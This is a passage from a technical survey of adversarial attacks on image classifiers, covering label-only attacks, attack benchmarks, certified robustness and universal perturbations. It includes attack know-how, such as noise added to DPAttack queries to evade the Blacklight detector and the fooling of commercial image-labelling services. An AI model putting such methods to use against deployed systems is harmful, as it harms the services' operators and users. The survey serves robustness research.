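Suppose one sixteenth of the patterns contain half of the normal's squared length. Restricting the probes to those patterns makes the squared cosine eight times as large, as would using eight times as many probes. But the cosine then cannot exceed √0.5, so on a flat boundary the perturbation will be at least 41% longer than necessary. The restriction should therefore help most when queries are scarce.

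Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, estimate the normal to the boundary in a learned space instead. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, represents each image as a short list of numbers, which are its coordinates in that space. The attack then adds the difference between two reconstructions to the original image, so errors common to both largely cancel. They argue that flat approximations fail where the boundary bends sharply, and search along a semicircle instead of a straight line. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, they report perturbations six times smaller than those of earlier methods.

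Xu and colleagues search the full space but reuse past estimates through momentum, a running combination of earlier search directions. Their method can also add gradients from other networks that the attacker can access.

### How distance falls with queries

Two of the original papers report median Euclidean distances on ImageNet for ResNet-50, when any wrong label counts as a success.

| Attack | Tested by | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
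|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Chen and colleagues | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump | Chen and colleagues | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump | Rahmati and colleagues | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| GeoDA, full space | Rahmati and colleagues | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, low frequencies | Rahmati and colleagues | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

Estimating the normal is much more efficient than a random walk. The low-frequency restriction shortens GeoDA's perturbations by 31% at 1,000 queries but by only 5% at 20,000, as expected from the argument above.

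The ranking of HopSkipJump and GeoDA is less certain. GeoDA does better in Rahmati and colleagues' test on 350 images, but HopSkipJump's original figures, from 100 images, are better than GeoDA's at 5,000 and 20,000 queries. The GeoDA paper is also inconsistent about its query budgets, since its appendix gives the same three full-space distances for 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries.

All these distances are far above the 0.09 that SuperDeepFool found with 37 gradients. Much of the gap comes from noise in the estimated normal. With 20,000 queries, GeoDA's schedule leaves about 5,800 probes for the last round. On their own, these probes give an estimate about 81 degrees from the true normal, which makes the perturbation 6.4 times the minimum on a flat boundary.

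### A label-only attack from 2026

DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, searches for the boundary without estimating a normal. They designed it mainly for the maximum norm, so it considers only directions that change every entry by the same amount, up or down. To choose a starting direction without any queries, the attack measures how strongly each frequency varies across blocks of the original image, draws random noise with the same variances, and keeps only the signs. On ResNet-50, this starting direction reached the boundary at a median Euclidean distance of 26.1, compared with 46.7 for Gaussian noise.

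The attack then flips the signs of whole groups of entries and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. The groups follow runs of equal signs in the starting direction, which reduces the number of units to search from about 150,000 to between 6,000 and 20,000, depending on the block size.

The paper reports how often the attack succeeds within a Euclidean distance of 5. Against ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images, the version that chooses its own block size succeeded on 18% of images with 100 queries, 44.5% with 1,000 and 63.5% with 5,000. Its median distance was therefore above 5 at 1,000 queries and at most 5 at 5,000.

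In the paper's tests, this is a large improvement on HopSkipJump, which succeeded on only 10% of images with 5,000 queries. But Chen and colleagues reported a median distance of 2.30 for HopSkipJump with the same budget and type of network, so more than half of their images would have passed the same test. The 2026 comparison therefore probably understates HopSkipJump's performance. DPAttack looks strongest with very few queries, and its equal-sized changes put it at a disadvantage under the Euclidean norm.

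It needed far fewer queries under the norm it was designed for. With changes of up to 0.05 per entry, it fooled four commercial image-labelling services on 75% to 100% of images, using about 20 queries on average. Changing every entry of a 224 × 224 image by 0.05 gives a Euclidean distance of 19, larger than any of the HopSkipJump or GeoDA distances in the table.

### Hidden gradients and visible queries

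Gradient masking does not stop these attacks, because a defence that leaves the boundary in place also leaves the labels around it unchanged. Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on defensively distilled networks, where the fast gradient attack failed completely. The median perturbation was longer than on ordinary networks, by 8% for MNIST and 52% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is substantial, but the adversarial examples were still close to the original images.

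Chen and colleagues found the same on MNIST. With 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded within a Euclidean distance of 3 on 91% of images against a distilled network and 93% against a defence that takes a majority vote over random points around the input. The voting made labels near the boundary unpredictable, so the researchers had to make the binary search less precise. An adversarially trained network was much more robust. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump fooled it on 11% of images, compared with 7.4% for a gradient attack, so hidden gradients cannot account for most of its robustness.

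The more queries an attack makes, the more chances a defender has to detect it. In 2019, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 20,000 queries would have taken about 11 minutes and the Boundary Attack's 1,200,000 about 11 hours. The queries also closely resemble one another. Blacklight, a defence that compares each query with recent ones, detected every HopSkipJump run in Liu and colleagues' tests, after about nine queries on average. But when they added random noise to DPAttack's queries, Blacklight detected none of its runs, and the attack succeeded on 43% of images within 100 queries.

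## How close the attacks come to the true minimum

The distance d(x) that an attack finds is an upper bound on the true distance Δ(x), so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Researchers tighten this bound by combining many attacks, and they establish a lower bound by proving that no perturbation shorter than some length changes the label.

### Robustness curves and the attack frontier

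A robustness curve plots the share ρ(ε) of test inputs with d(x) > ε against ε. Inputs that the network already misclassifies have d(x) = 0, so the curve starts at the ordinary accuracy. The area under the curve is the average d(x) over the test inputs.

Different attacks fail on different inputs. The attack frontier is the curve obtained by taking, for each input, the smallest distance that any attack in a pool finds. It is the lowest curve the pool can produce, though adding another attack may lower it further.

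*AttackBench* scores each attack by how close its curve comes to the frontier. Let ε₀ be the smallest ε at which the frontier reaches zero, A the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the frontier. The optimality index is

(ρ(0)ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)ε₀ − A*).

The product ρ(0)ε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds within ε₀. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the frontier scores 1. Suppose two attacks find these distances for four images, all of which the network classifies correctly:

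| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Here ε₀ is 0.8 and the area under the frontier is 0.5. Up to ε₀, both attacks have an area of 0.525, so both score 0.275 / 0.3, or about 0.92. Attack B's perturbation for the fourth image is 50% too long, but this does not lower its score because the comparison stops at ε₀.

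The score also depends on the hardest image. If attack A and the frontier both had a distance of 8 for the fourth image, A's score would be 0.996, even though its error on the second image would be unchanged. A score of 99% therefore does not mean that the attack's distances are within 1% of the frontier's.

The benchmark covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 queries per image. The table gives some of the average scores under the Euclidean norm on five CIFAR-10 networks.

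| Attack | Optimality | Images on which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9% | 100% |
| APGD, with a search over ε | 92.9% | 100% |
| PDGD | 91.7% | 99% |
| FMN | 90.8% | 99.5% |
| DeepFool, Foolbox library | 40.6% | 98.6% |
| DeepFool, ART library | 32.3% | 84.9% |
| Brendel–Bethge, Foolbox library | 30.9% | 38.3% |

DeepFool used only about 500 of the 2,000 queries allowed in Foolbox, so a lack of queries does not explain its low score. The Brendel–Bethge score mostly reflects outright failures, which may be due more to the code or the starting images than to the method.

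An attack's implementation can affect its score more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet, one library's version of APGD scored 95.9% under the Euclidean norm, while the original code, which used a different default loss, scored 36.2%. Implementation differences may also explain why DDN had the best Euclidean score on both datasets but did much worse than FMN on ImageNet in Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' tests.

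### AutoAttack and ensembles with a query budget

No attack in the benchmark scored 100%, which is a reason to combine several. AutoAttack, the usual combination, runs two versions of APGD with different losses, then FAB, then Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a single ε.

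Scionis and colleagues object that testing at a single ε gives only one point on the curve, that AutoAttack does not estimate how far its result is from the best possible one, and that users cannot trade accuracy against computation. They propose instead the minimum-norm ensembles described earlier, with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

They collected 30 networks with defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and used 1,000 images for each. They chose the ensembles using 17 of the networks and held out the other 13 for testing. They divided the queries greedily, measuring gains by the average optimality index, and allowed each run of an attack up to 1,000 queries in steps of 100. The larger ensembles extend the smaller ones, so a user can stop at 4,000 queries and resume later.

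The procedure never selected DDN for the Euclidean ensembles, even though DDN was in the pool and is the top Euclidean attack in *AttackBench*. An attack that is strong on its own adds little if the other attacks already find equally short perturbations.

With 4,000 queries, the Euclidean ensemble matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the 13 held-out networks. It averaged 98.8%, compared with about 97.1% for AutoAttack, and reached 99.6% with 12,000 queries. The ensembles' average scores on the held-out networks differed by less than 0.4 percentage points from those on the networks used to build them.

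This comparison favours the ensembles in two ways. The frontier comes from the same pool as the ensembles, and AutoAttack is not part of it. The group also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by joining about ten measured points with straight lines. These lines lie above the true curve wherever it is convex, which lowers AutoAttack's score.

Robust accuracy at AutoAttack's standard limit avoids both problems. The Euclidean ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out networks at every budget. The table lists five of these networks by the paper's codes. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

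| Network | Limit | AutoAttack (queries) | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 64.2% (6,338) | 63.4% | 62.7% |
| C16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 7.4% (903) | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| C19, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 71.1% (7,006) | 70.5% | 70.3% |
| I3, ImageNet | 3.0 | 20.3% (2,204) | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| I9, ImageNet | 3.0 | 31.6% (3,231) | 28.9% | 27.4% |

On I3, measured robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%, so AutoAttack had missed perturbations within the limit for almost a quarter of the images that had withstood it. The ensemble's gain came partly from extra computation, because AutoAttack stops on an image once it succeeds and used only about 2,200 queries on I3. But on C6 and C19, the ensemble did better than AutoAttack with fewer queries.

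The ensembles' advantage over AutoAttack was smaller under other norms. With 12,000 queries and AutoAttack's standard limits, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks under the norm that sums the absolute changes. Under the maximum norm, they did so on only 5, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. Researchers have developed attacks and defences mainly for the maximum norm, which may explain why the ensembles had so little room to improve on AutoAttack there.

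### Rankings that change with distance and norm

Two robustness curves can cross, so which network is more accurate can depend on ε. At a Euclidean limit of 0.5, C19 keeps 70.3% accuracy under the largest ensemble and C9 keeps 58.9%. C9 overtakes C19 beyond that limit and has a slightly greater total area under its curve.

Such changes are common. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 networks by AutoAttack at ten Euclidean limits, 17 moved by at least five places. That count depends on the range of limits, since at very small limits the networks are ranked by ordinary accuracy. Even so, a leaderboard at one limit is a poor guide to the rankings at others.

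The group defined a Defense Optimality Index to rank networks without choosing a limit on perturbation size. For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in the collection achieves. These distances give a "defence frontier". A network's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under that frontier. The index still gives weight to perturbations of all sizes, including some that may not matter for a particular use.

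The table shows how five of the CIFAR-10 networks rank out of 20 on this index.

| Network | Norm used in training | Number of changed pixels | Sum of changes | Euclidean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | Maximum | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | Sum of changes | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | Sum, Euclidean and maximum | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | Euclidean | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | Number of changed pixels | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

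C6 and C16 each rank first under their own norm and in the bottom half under the others. C9 was trained against three norms but does not rank near the top under all of them. The ImageNet rankings agree more closely, with the same three networks near the top under all four norms.

The distances behind these rankings are still upper bounds. The pool omits DeepFool, SuperDeepFool, FAB, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the Brendel–Bethge attack. In Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' tests, SuperDeepFool often found shorter perturbations than ALMA and FMN, which are in the pool, so adding it might lower the frontier and change some rankings. The query budgets also exclude the queries used to run the whole pool when choosing the ensembles.

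However, an upper bound can settle some comparisons early, because extra queries can only lower a network's curve. Under the maximum norm, C9's curve after 4,000 queries was already below C6's after 12,000, so more queries on C9 could not have reversed the result.

### Exact verification

A certified radius is a lower bound on Δ(x), and the distance found by a successful attack is an upper bound, so the true distance lies between them. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of images in a dataset that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The true robust accuracy at ε lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack.

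In principle, a complete verifier can calculate the true minimum distance Δ(x). Given x and ε, it either proves that no perturbation of length up to ε changes the label or returns one that does. Setting ε to the midpoint of the range of possible distances halves that range with each call, so ten calls locate Δ(x) to within a thousandth of the starting range.

Each call can take an enormous amount of computation. In a network whose units switch on and off, the scores are linear as long as no unit switches. If 100 units can each be on or off within the ball around x, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations to consider. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that the problem is NP-complete.

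Incomplete verifiers save time by replacing the set of scores the network could produce with a larger, simpler set. If the label is the same throughout the larger set, this proves that the network is robust. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown", even though the network may be robust. According to the tutorial, these methods are still too slow for systems that must respond in real time.

### Lipschitz bounds

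A much faster certificate uses a limit on how quickly the scores can change. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r moves its list of scores by a Euclidean distance of at most Lr. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2 Lr, since one score can rise while the other falls. If m is the margin between the highest score and the second highest, the label cannot change within

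R = m / (√2 L).

A margin of 0.7 and L = 1 give a radius of about 0.49. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, states a version of this theorem for other norms. When a single score decides between two classes, the formula has no √2. In the earlier linear example, with a score of −10 and w = (3, 4), L is 5 and the radius is 2, which equals the true distance.

For a deep network, it is hard to find a small valid L. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid L, but it may be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged and have a true constant of 1. Using 4 instead of 1 would reduce the certified radius to a quarter of its size.

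Many certified networks avoid this problem by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing lengths, so each such layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Training must also enlarge the margins, or the certificates will be valid but close to zero. Even then, a certificate underestimates the distance to the decision boundary wherever the margin falls more slowly than the bound allows.

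*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reported the best deterministic Euclidean results of early 2026. Its training method moves each weight matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, and its network shifts parts of the image sideways instead of using convolutions. The table compares the network with earlier Lipschitz networks. Radii are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and radius | Earlier network: clean / certified accuracy | LipNeXt: clean / certified accuracy |
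|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | 87.2% / 78.3% | 92.7% / 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.28 | 87.2% / 67.4% | 92.7% / 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.42 | 87.2% / 54.5% | 92.7% / 55.8% |
| ImageNet, 0.14 | 52.3% / 40.7% | 57.0% / 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | 18.8% / 14.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The earlier network is BRONet (2025) in every row except the last, where it is LiResNet. Both CIFAR-10 networks and BRONet on ImageNet were trained on extra images from a generative model.

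LipNeXt's clearest gain is at radius 1 on ImageNet. At radius 0.14, it is only half a point ahead of BRONet in certified accuracy, although it did not need the extra images. LipNeXt is also much larger, with 2 billion parameters on ImageNet compared with BRONet's 86 million. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii, so no single network achieved both results.

Certified accuracy remains well below accuracy measured under attack. C11, the top CIFAR-10 network on Scionis and colleagues' Euclidean index, kept 77.1% accuracy against attacks limited to perturbations of size 0.5, while LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. Because these are different networks, the gap reflects real differences in robustness as well as looseness in the certificate and perturbations that the attacks missed.

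The Lipschitz method also does not work for standard attention, the central operation in transformers, because no fixed L limits how fast attention's output can change. According to Brau and colleagues' tutorial, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier, but it certifies a new classifier built from the original. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of x, many times over, and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. Suppose the top label has probability p_A under this noise and the next most likely label has p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed label cannot change within

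R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard bell curve lies. If all other labels together have probability 1 − p_A, the formula gives at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes this result as the strongest known Euclidean radius.

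The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance R from x, only the component of the noise along the normal matters, so the noisy point stays on the original side with probability Φ(R/σ). Setting this equal to p_A gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Moving x to the boundary reduces the probability to one half, where the label is about to change. The theorem shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, since no other arrangement of labels with the same p_A makes the probability fall faster as x moves.

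The noise is far longer than the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, its typical length is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image and 194 for a 224 × 224 colour image, the same as for the typical image in the first section. Ordinary networks cannot recognise much in such noise, so researchers usually train the original classifier on noisy images.

Kao, Ko and Lu (2020), in *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation*, list three drawbacks of randomized smoothing. Training with noise reduces accuracy on clean images, each certificate requires many samples, and there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong, because the method uses a statistical lower bound on p_A in place of its unknown exact value. The number of samples also limits the certified radius, even when all of them agree. With σ = 0.5 and an allowed error rate of 0.1%, 1,000 unanimous samples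 give a lower bound of 0.9931 on p_A and a radius of 1.23, while 100,000 give a radius of 1.91. Researchers are still trying to reduce this computation, for example in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

To avoid randomness, Kao and colleagues compressed each image into a few features, replaced the last part of the network with a smooth polynomial, and solved numerically for a point on the boundary. They call the distance to that point a certified radius, but the solver may stop at a boundary point that is not the nearest. Like an attack's distance, the radius can therefore exceed the true minimum.

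### Bounding the error near the boundary

Another approach tries to turn an attack's distance into a lower bound. In their 2022 paper, Brau and colleagues search for the boundary along the gradient at x. Let t(x) be the distance to the first crossing. They prove that, for inputs close enough to the boundary,

Δ(x) ≤ t(x) ≤ cΔ(x),

where c is a constant between √2 and 2. If this holds, no perturbation shorter than t(x)/c changes the label.

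The proof limits both the gradient's direction and how much the boundary bends. Let r = Δ(x), and suppose the gradient at x is within an angle α of the normal at the nearest boundary point. Suppose also that the nearby boundary stays inside a layer extending βr to either side of its tangent plane at that point. The far side of this layer is (1 + β)r from x, measured at right angles to the plane, so a straight path at an angle α to the normal must cross the boundary within (1 + β)r / cos α. The proof sets β to cos 2α, which makes this length 2r cos α, so c = 2 cos α. An angle of about 43 degrees gives c ≈ 1.461, the value for which the proof's formula guarantees the inequality out to the greatest distance from the boundary.

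The theorem assumes that the score is infinitely differentiable, that its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, and that the boundary does not extend to infinity. Most networks violate the first assumption because their units switch on and off abruptly. Brau and colleagues argue that a smooth function could stand in for the network on the inputs of interest. But a smooth function that closely follows a sharp bend has very large second derivatives, which shrink the region where the theorem applies.

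The main weakness is that this region is small. For c = 1.461, the formula guarantees a distance of about 0.135 times the smallest gradient length near the boundary, divided by the largest Hessian norm there. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' curvature tests, the average ratio of Hessian norm to gradient length was 74. That average gives a distance of about 0.002, while the median distance to the boundary was about 0.09. The theorem requires the worst case, not the average, so the guaranteed region would be even smaller.

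In practice, Brau and colleagues estimate the region from data. They tested four networks, one each for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Their "ground truth" was the shortest perturbation that any of DeepFool, DDN or a long penalty search found, so it too is an upper bound on the true minimum. The table gives average distances for images fairly close to the boundary.

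| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search along the gradient | 1.467 | 0.385 | 0.483 | 1.667 |
| DeepFool | 1.526 | 0.318 | 0.346 | 1.516 |
| DDN | 1.287 | 0.281 | 0.338 | 1.343 |
| Shortest found | 1.172 | 0.255 | 0.283 | 1.204 |

On CIFAR-10, the search along the gradient gives an average distance of 0.483, which is 71% longer than the 0.283 average of the shortest perturbations found. Dividing 0.483 by c = 1.461 gives 0.33, which is still above 0.283, so t(x)/c fails as a lower bound for at least one of these images.

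The group therefore looked for the distance below which the inequality held on a random 60% of the test images. For c = 1.461, this distance was 0.59 for MNIST, 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.58 for traffic signs. A user can check whether an input is inside the region without knowing Δ(x), because Δ(x) is at most t(x) and it is therefore enough for t(x) to be below the estimated limit.

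On about 8 of the 3,282 test images inside the estimated regions, t(x)/c exceeded the shortest known distance, with at least one failure for each network. For comparison, the group tested CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound from gradients at random points near x. CLEVER failed on 32% to 67% of the images, but the group allowed it only 20 evaluations instead of the recommended 512,000.

An error rate of about 0.2% is low for an estimate that needs roughly 17 evaluations per class. But a certificate must hold for every input, and these failures show that the estimated regions were too large. The true failure rate may be higher, because a shorter perturbation could exist for some of the images that passed.

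## Building one perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single vector that changes the labels of most photographs when added to them. They found such vectors for all six ImageNet networks they tested. Someone who has one of these vectors can attack a new image by adding it, without computing a gradient or querying the network.

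### The aim and the algorithm

The vector v must meet two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here x is a natural image drawn at random, ξ is the maximum length of v, and δ is the share of images that may keep their predicted labels. With δ = 0.2, for example, v must change the predicted labels of at least 80% of images. The second condition compares two predictions by the same network, so the attacker does not need to know the correct labels.

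Nobody can check every natural image, so the algorithm works on a sample X:

1. Set v = 0.
2. Take the next image x_i in X. If v already changes its label, skip it.
3. Otherwise run DeepFool from x_i + v to find a short extra step that changes the label.
4. Add the step to v.
5. If v now exceeds the limit ξ, replace it with the nearest vector within the limit.
6. After the last image, compute the share of X whose labels v changes. Stop if the share is at least 1 − δ, and otherwise go through X again.

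Under the Euclidean norm, line 5 multiplies v by ξ/‖v‖, which shortens v without changing its direction. Under the maximum norm, it clips each entry to the range from −ξ to ξ, which can change v's direction. In both cases, DeepFool looks for the extra step with the smallest Euclidean length.

### An example with three images

Suppose three images each have a flat boundary at distance 1, and the normals n pointing towards these boundaries are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Adding v moves an image a distance n · v towards its boundary, so the remaining distance is 1 − n · v and the shortest extra step is (1 − n · v) n. As before, reaching the boundary counts as changing the label. For now, the length of v is not limited.

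| Image | Distance covered by the current v | Extra step | New v |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second | 0.6 | (0.24, 0.32) | (1.24, 0.32) |
| Third | 0.8 | (0.16, −0.12) | (1.40, 0.20) |

The final vector moves the images 1.40, 1.00 and 1.00 units towards their boundaries, so one pass reaches all three boundaries. Its length is √2, or about 1.41, compared with 1 for the minimal perturbation of any one image.

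No shorter vector would work. The second and third normals are perpendicular, and a vector with a component of at least 1 along each of two perpendicular directions has length at least √2.

### What the algorithm does not guarantee

The result depends on the order of the images. If the algorithm takes the second image first, then the first and the third, it ends at (1.54, 0.39). This vector also reaches all three boundaries, but its length is 1.59. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that they are looking for a universal perturbation that is small enough, not the smallest one. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes the result as one of many possible solutions and not necessarily the best.

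The algorithm can also miss a good solution within the length limit. If ξ is 1.2 in the example, no allowed vector reaches all three boundaries, but (1, 0.5) has length 1.12 and reaches the first two. The algorithm, taking the images in their original order, ends its first pass at (1.19, 0.13), which reaches only the first boundary. From then on, every step to the second or third boundary makes v too long, and shortening v leaves the image just short of that boundary again. No later pass gets v to more than one boundary at a time.

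Progress may not be steady even without a limit. For example, a fourth image could have its boundary 1 unit away in the direction (−1, 0), opposite to the first. After three images v is (1.40, 0.20), and the fourth requires a step of (−2.40, 0). This shortens v to (−1.00, 0.20), which reaches only the fourth boundary. The next pass brings v back to (1.40, 0.20), and the fourth image then returns it to (−1.00, 0.20). During every pass v reaches three of the four boundaries, but it reaches only one when the algorithm checks its success, so a target of 75% would keep the algorithm running forever. Putting the fourth image first would solve the problem in one pass.

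Dai and Shu (2019), in *Fast-UAP*, blame such conflicts for the algorithm's slowness. The smallest step for one image may point away from v, and adding it can then make v shorter. Their version shuffles the images before every pass and prefers steps that point in a similar direction to v, even if those steps are longer. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, point out that the original loop is not guaranteed to converge.

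### The fooling rates of 2016

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each vector from 10,000 ImageNet training images, an average of ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. They used two limits, a Euclidean length of 2,000 and a maximum change of 10 per entry, for pixel values from 0 to 255. Each limit is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image. The table gives the fooling rates, which count every changed label, whether or not the original label was correct.

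| Network | Euclidean limit, images used to compute v | Euclidean limit, validation images | Maximum-norm limit, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 85.9% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9% | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.0% |

Under the Euclidean limit, fooling rates on the validation images ranged from 82.0% to 90.3% and were at most 2.4 points below those on the images used to compute v. The algorithm had therefore found a direction that works on photographs in general, not just on its sample. Random vectors of length 2,000 changed only about 10% of CaffeNet's labels. The group attributed the difference to correlations between the boundary normals at different images, which they measured with a singular-value analysis.

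A universal perturbation is much longer than a perturbation made for one image. DeepFool's average for GoogLeNet in 2015 was 0.19% of the image's length, so a universal perturbation at 4% is about 21 times as long. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation of length 2,000 typically changes each colour value by about five grey levels. "Universal adversarial perturbations" calls perturbations of this size "quasi-imperceptible", and its pictures show only faint changes.

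The maximum-norm limit allows a vector to change every entry by 10, which gives it a Euclidean length of about 3,880, almost twice the Euclidean limit. Even so, the maximum-norm vectors did worse on the four deeper networks. This may be partly because clipping distorts steps that DeepFool chose for their Euclidean length.

Later research has mostly used the maximum norm. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) calls a limit of 10 grey levels a popular choice. Dai and Shu gave up the Euclidean limit because it does not restrict individual pixels, and their vectors often caused visible colour shifts, most noticeably at the image edges.

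### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers have rerun the original algorithm and got different results. The table compares three sets of validation fooling rates under the maximum-norm limit of 10. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports reruns with both 10,000 and 500 images. The last column shows the 500-image results, and all the others use 10,000 images.

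| Network | 2016 result | Dai and Shu | Zhang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 87.0% | 55.0% | 15.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 77.3% | 75.4% | 26.7% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 76.1% | 74.8% | 26.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | not run | 57.4% | 18.0% |

The results for the two VGG networks agree to within about 3 points, but those for GoogLeNet differ by 32 points. The stopping rule may explain some of the GoogLeNet gap. Dai and Shu set a target of 100% and continued until the fooling rate stopped rising, while a run with a lower target or fewer passes would produce a weaker vector. The choice of figure affects how a new attack compares with the original algorithm. Zhang and colleagues use the 2016 figure of 78.9% for GoogLeNet in one comparison and their own 55.0% in another, which makes the original algorithm look much weaker in the second.

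Shafahi and colleagues ran the original code on 5,000 images for ten passes, again with a maximum change of 10, and measured accuracy instead of the fooling rate. They prefer accuracy because the fooling rate also rises when a perturbation corrects a wrong label. The perturbation reduced VGG-16's validation accuracy from 70.9% to 36.0% and GoogLeNet's from 69.7% to 40.7%.

An accuracy of 36.0% is hard to reconcile with the original fooling rate of 78.3% for VGG-16. At that rate, fewer than 22% of images would keep their labels, so at least 14% of all images would have to change from a wrong label to the right one. The shorter run on half as many images more likely produced a weaker vector.

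The algorithm is also slow because it handles one image at a time. Ten passes took Shafahi and colleagues 6,076 seconds for VGG-16 and 9,856 seconds for GoogLeNet. An attacker has to run it only once, but a defender who wants many vectors for training has to run it again for each one.

### How many images the algorithm needs

In the 2016 experiments, a vector computed from 500 images changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on the validation set. Since ImageNet has 1,000 classes, at least half of them had no image in the sample. The vector's effect must therefore depend on something the classes have in common.

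Later results confirm this but suggest that strong vectors need many more images. With 500 images, Zhang and colleagues reached only 15.9% on GoogLeNet, about half the original figure. Dai and Shu needed about 6,500 images to reach 60% on ResNet-50.

Radji (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the experiment on a small scale with the Euclidean limit of 2,000. He adapted VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, to a dataset with 20 classes and computed a vector from 1,000 images. Its fooling rate was 56%, short of his 80% target, and about 40% on the whole validation set. A random vector had to be about five times as long to change 40% of the labels. The attack therefore also works on a network with few classes, but it generalised less well than in 2016, when each vector was computed from ten times as many images.

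### Many different solutions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five vectors for GoogLeNet by shuffling the 10,000 images differently each time. The cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, so the angle was at least 84 degrees. The vectors nevertheless have similar textures across the image.

These two observations are compatible because the cosine compares the vectors entry by entry. Two striped patterns can look the same to a person and still have a cosine near zero if the stripes are in different places. The network may be sensitive to a type of texture that can appear in many arrangements, each a separate direction in image space.

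### Dominant labels

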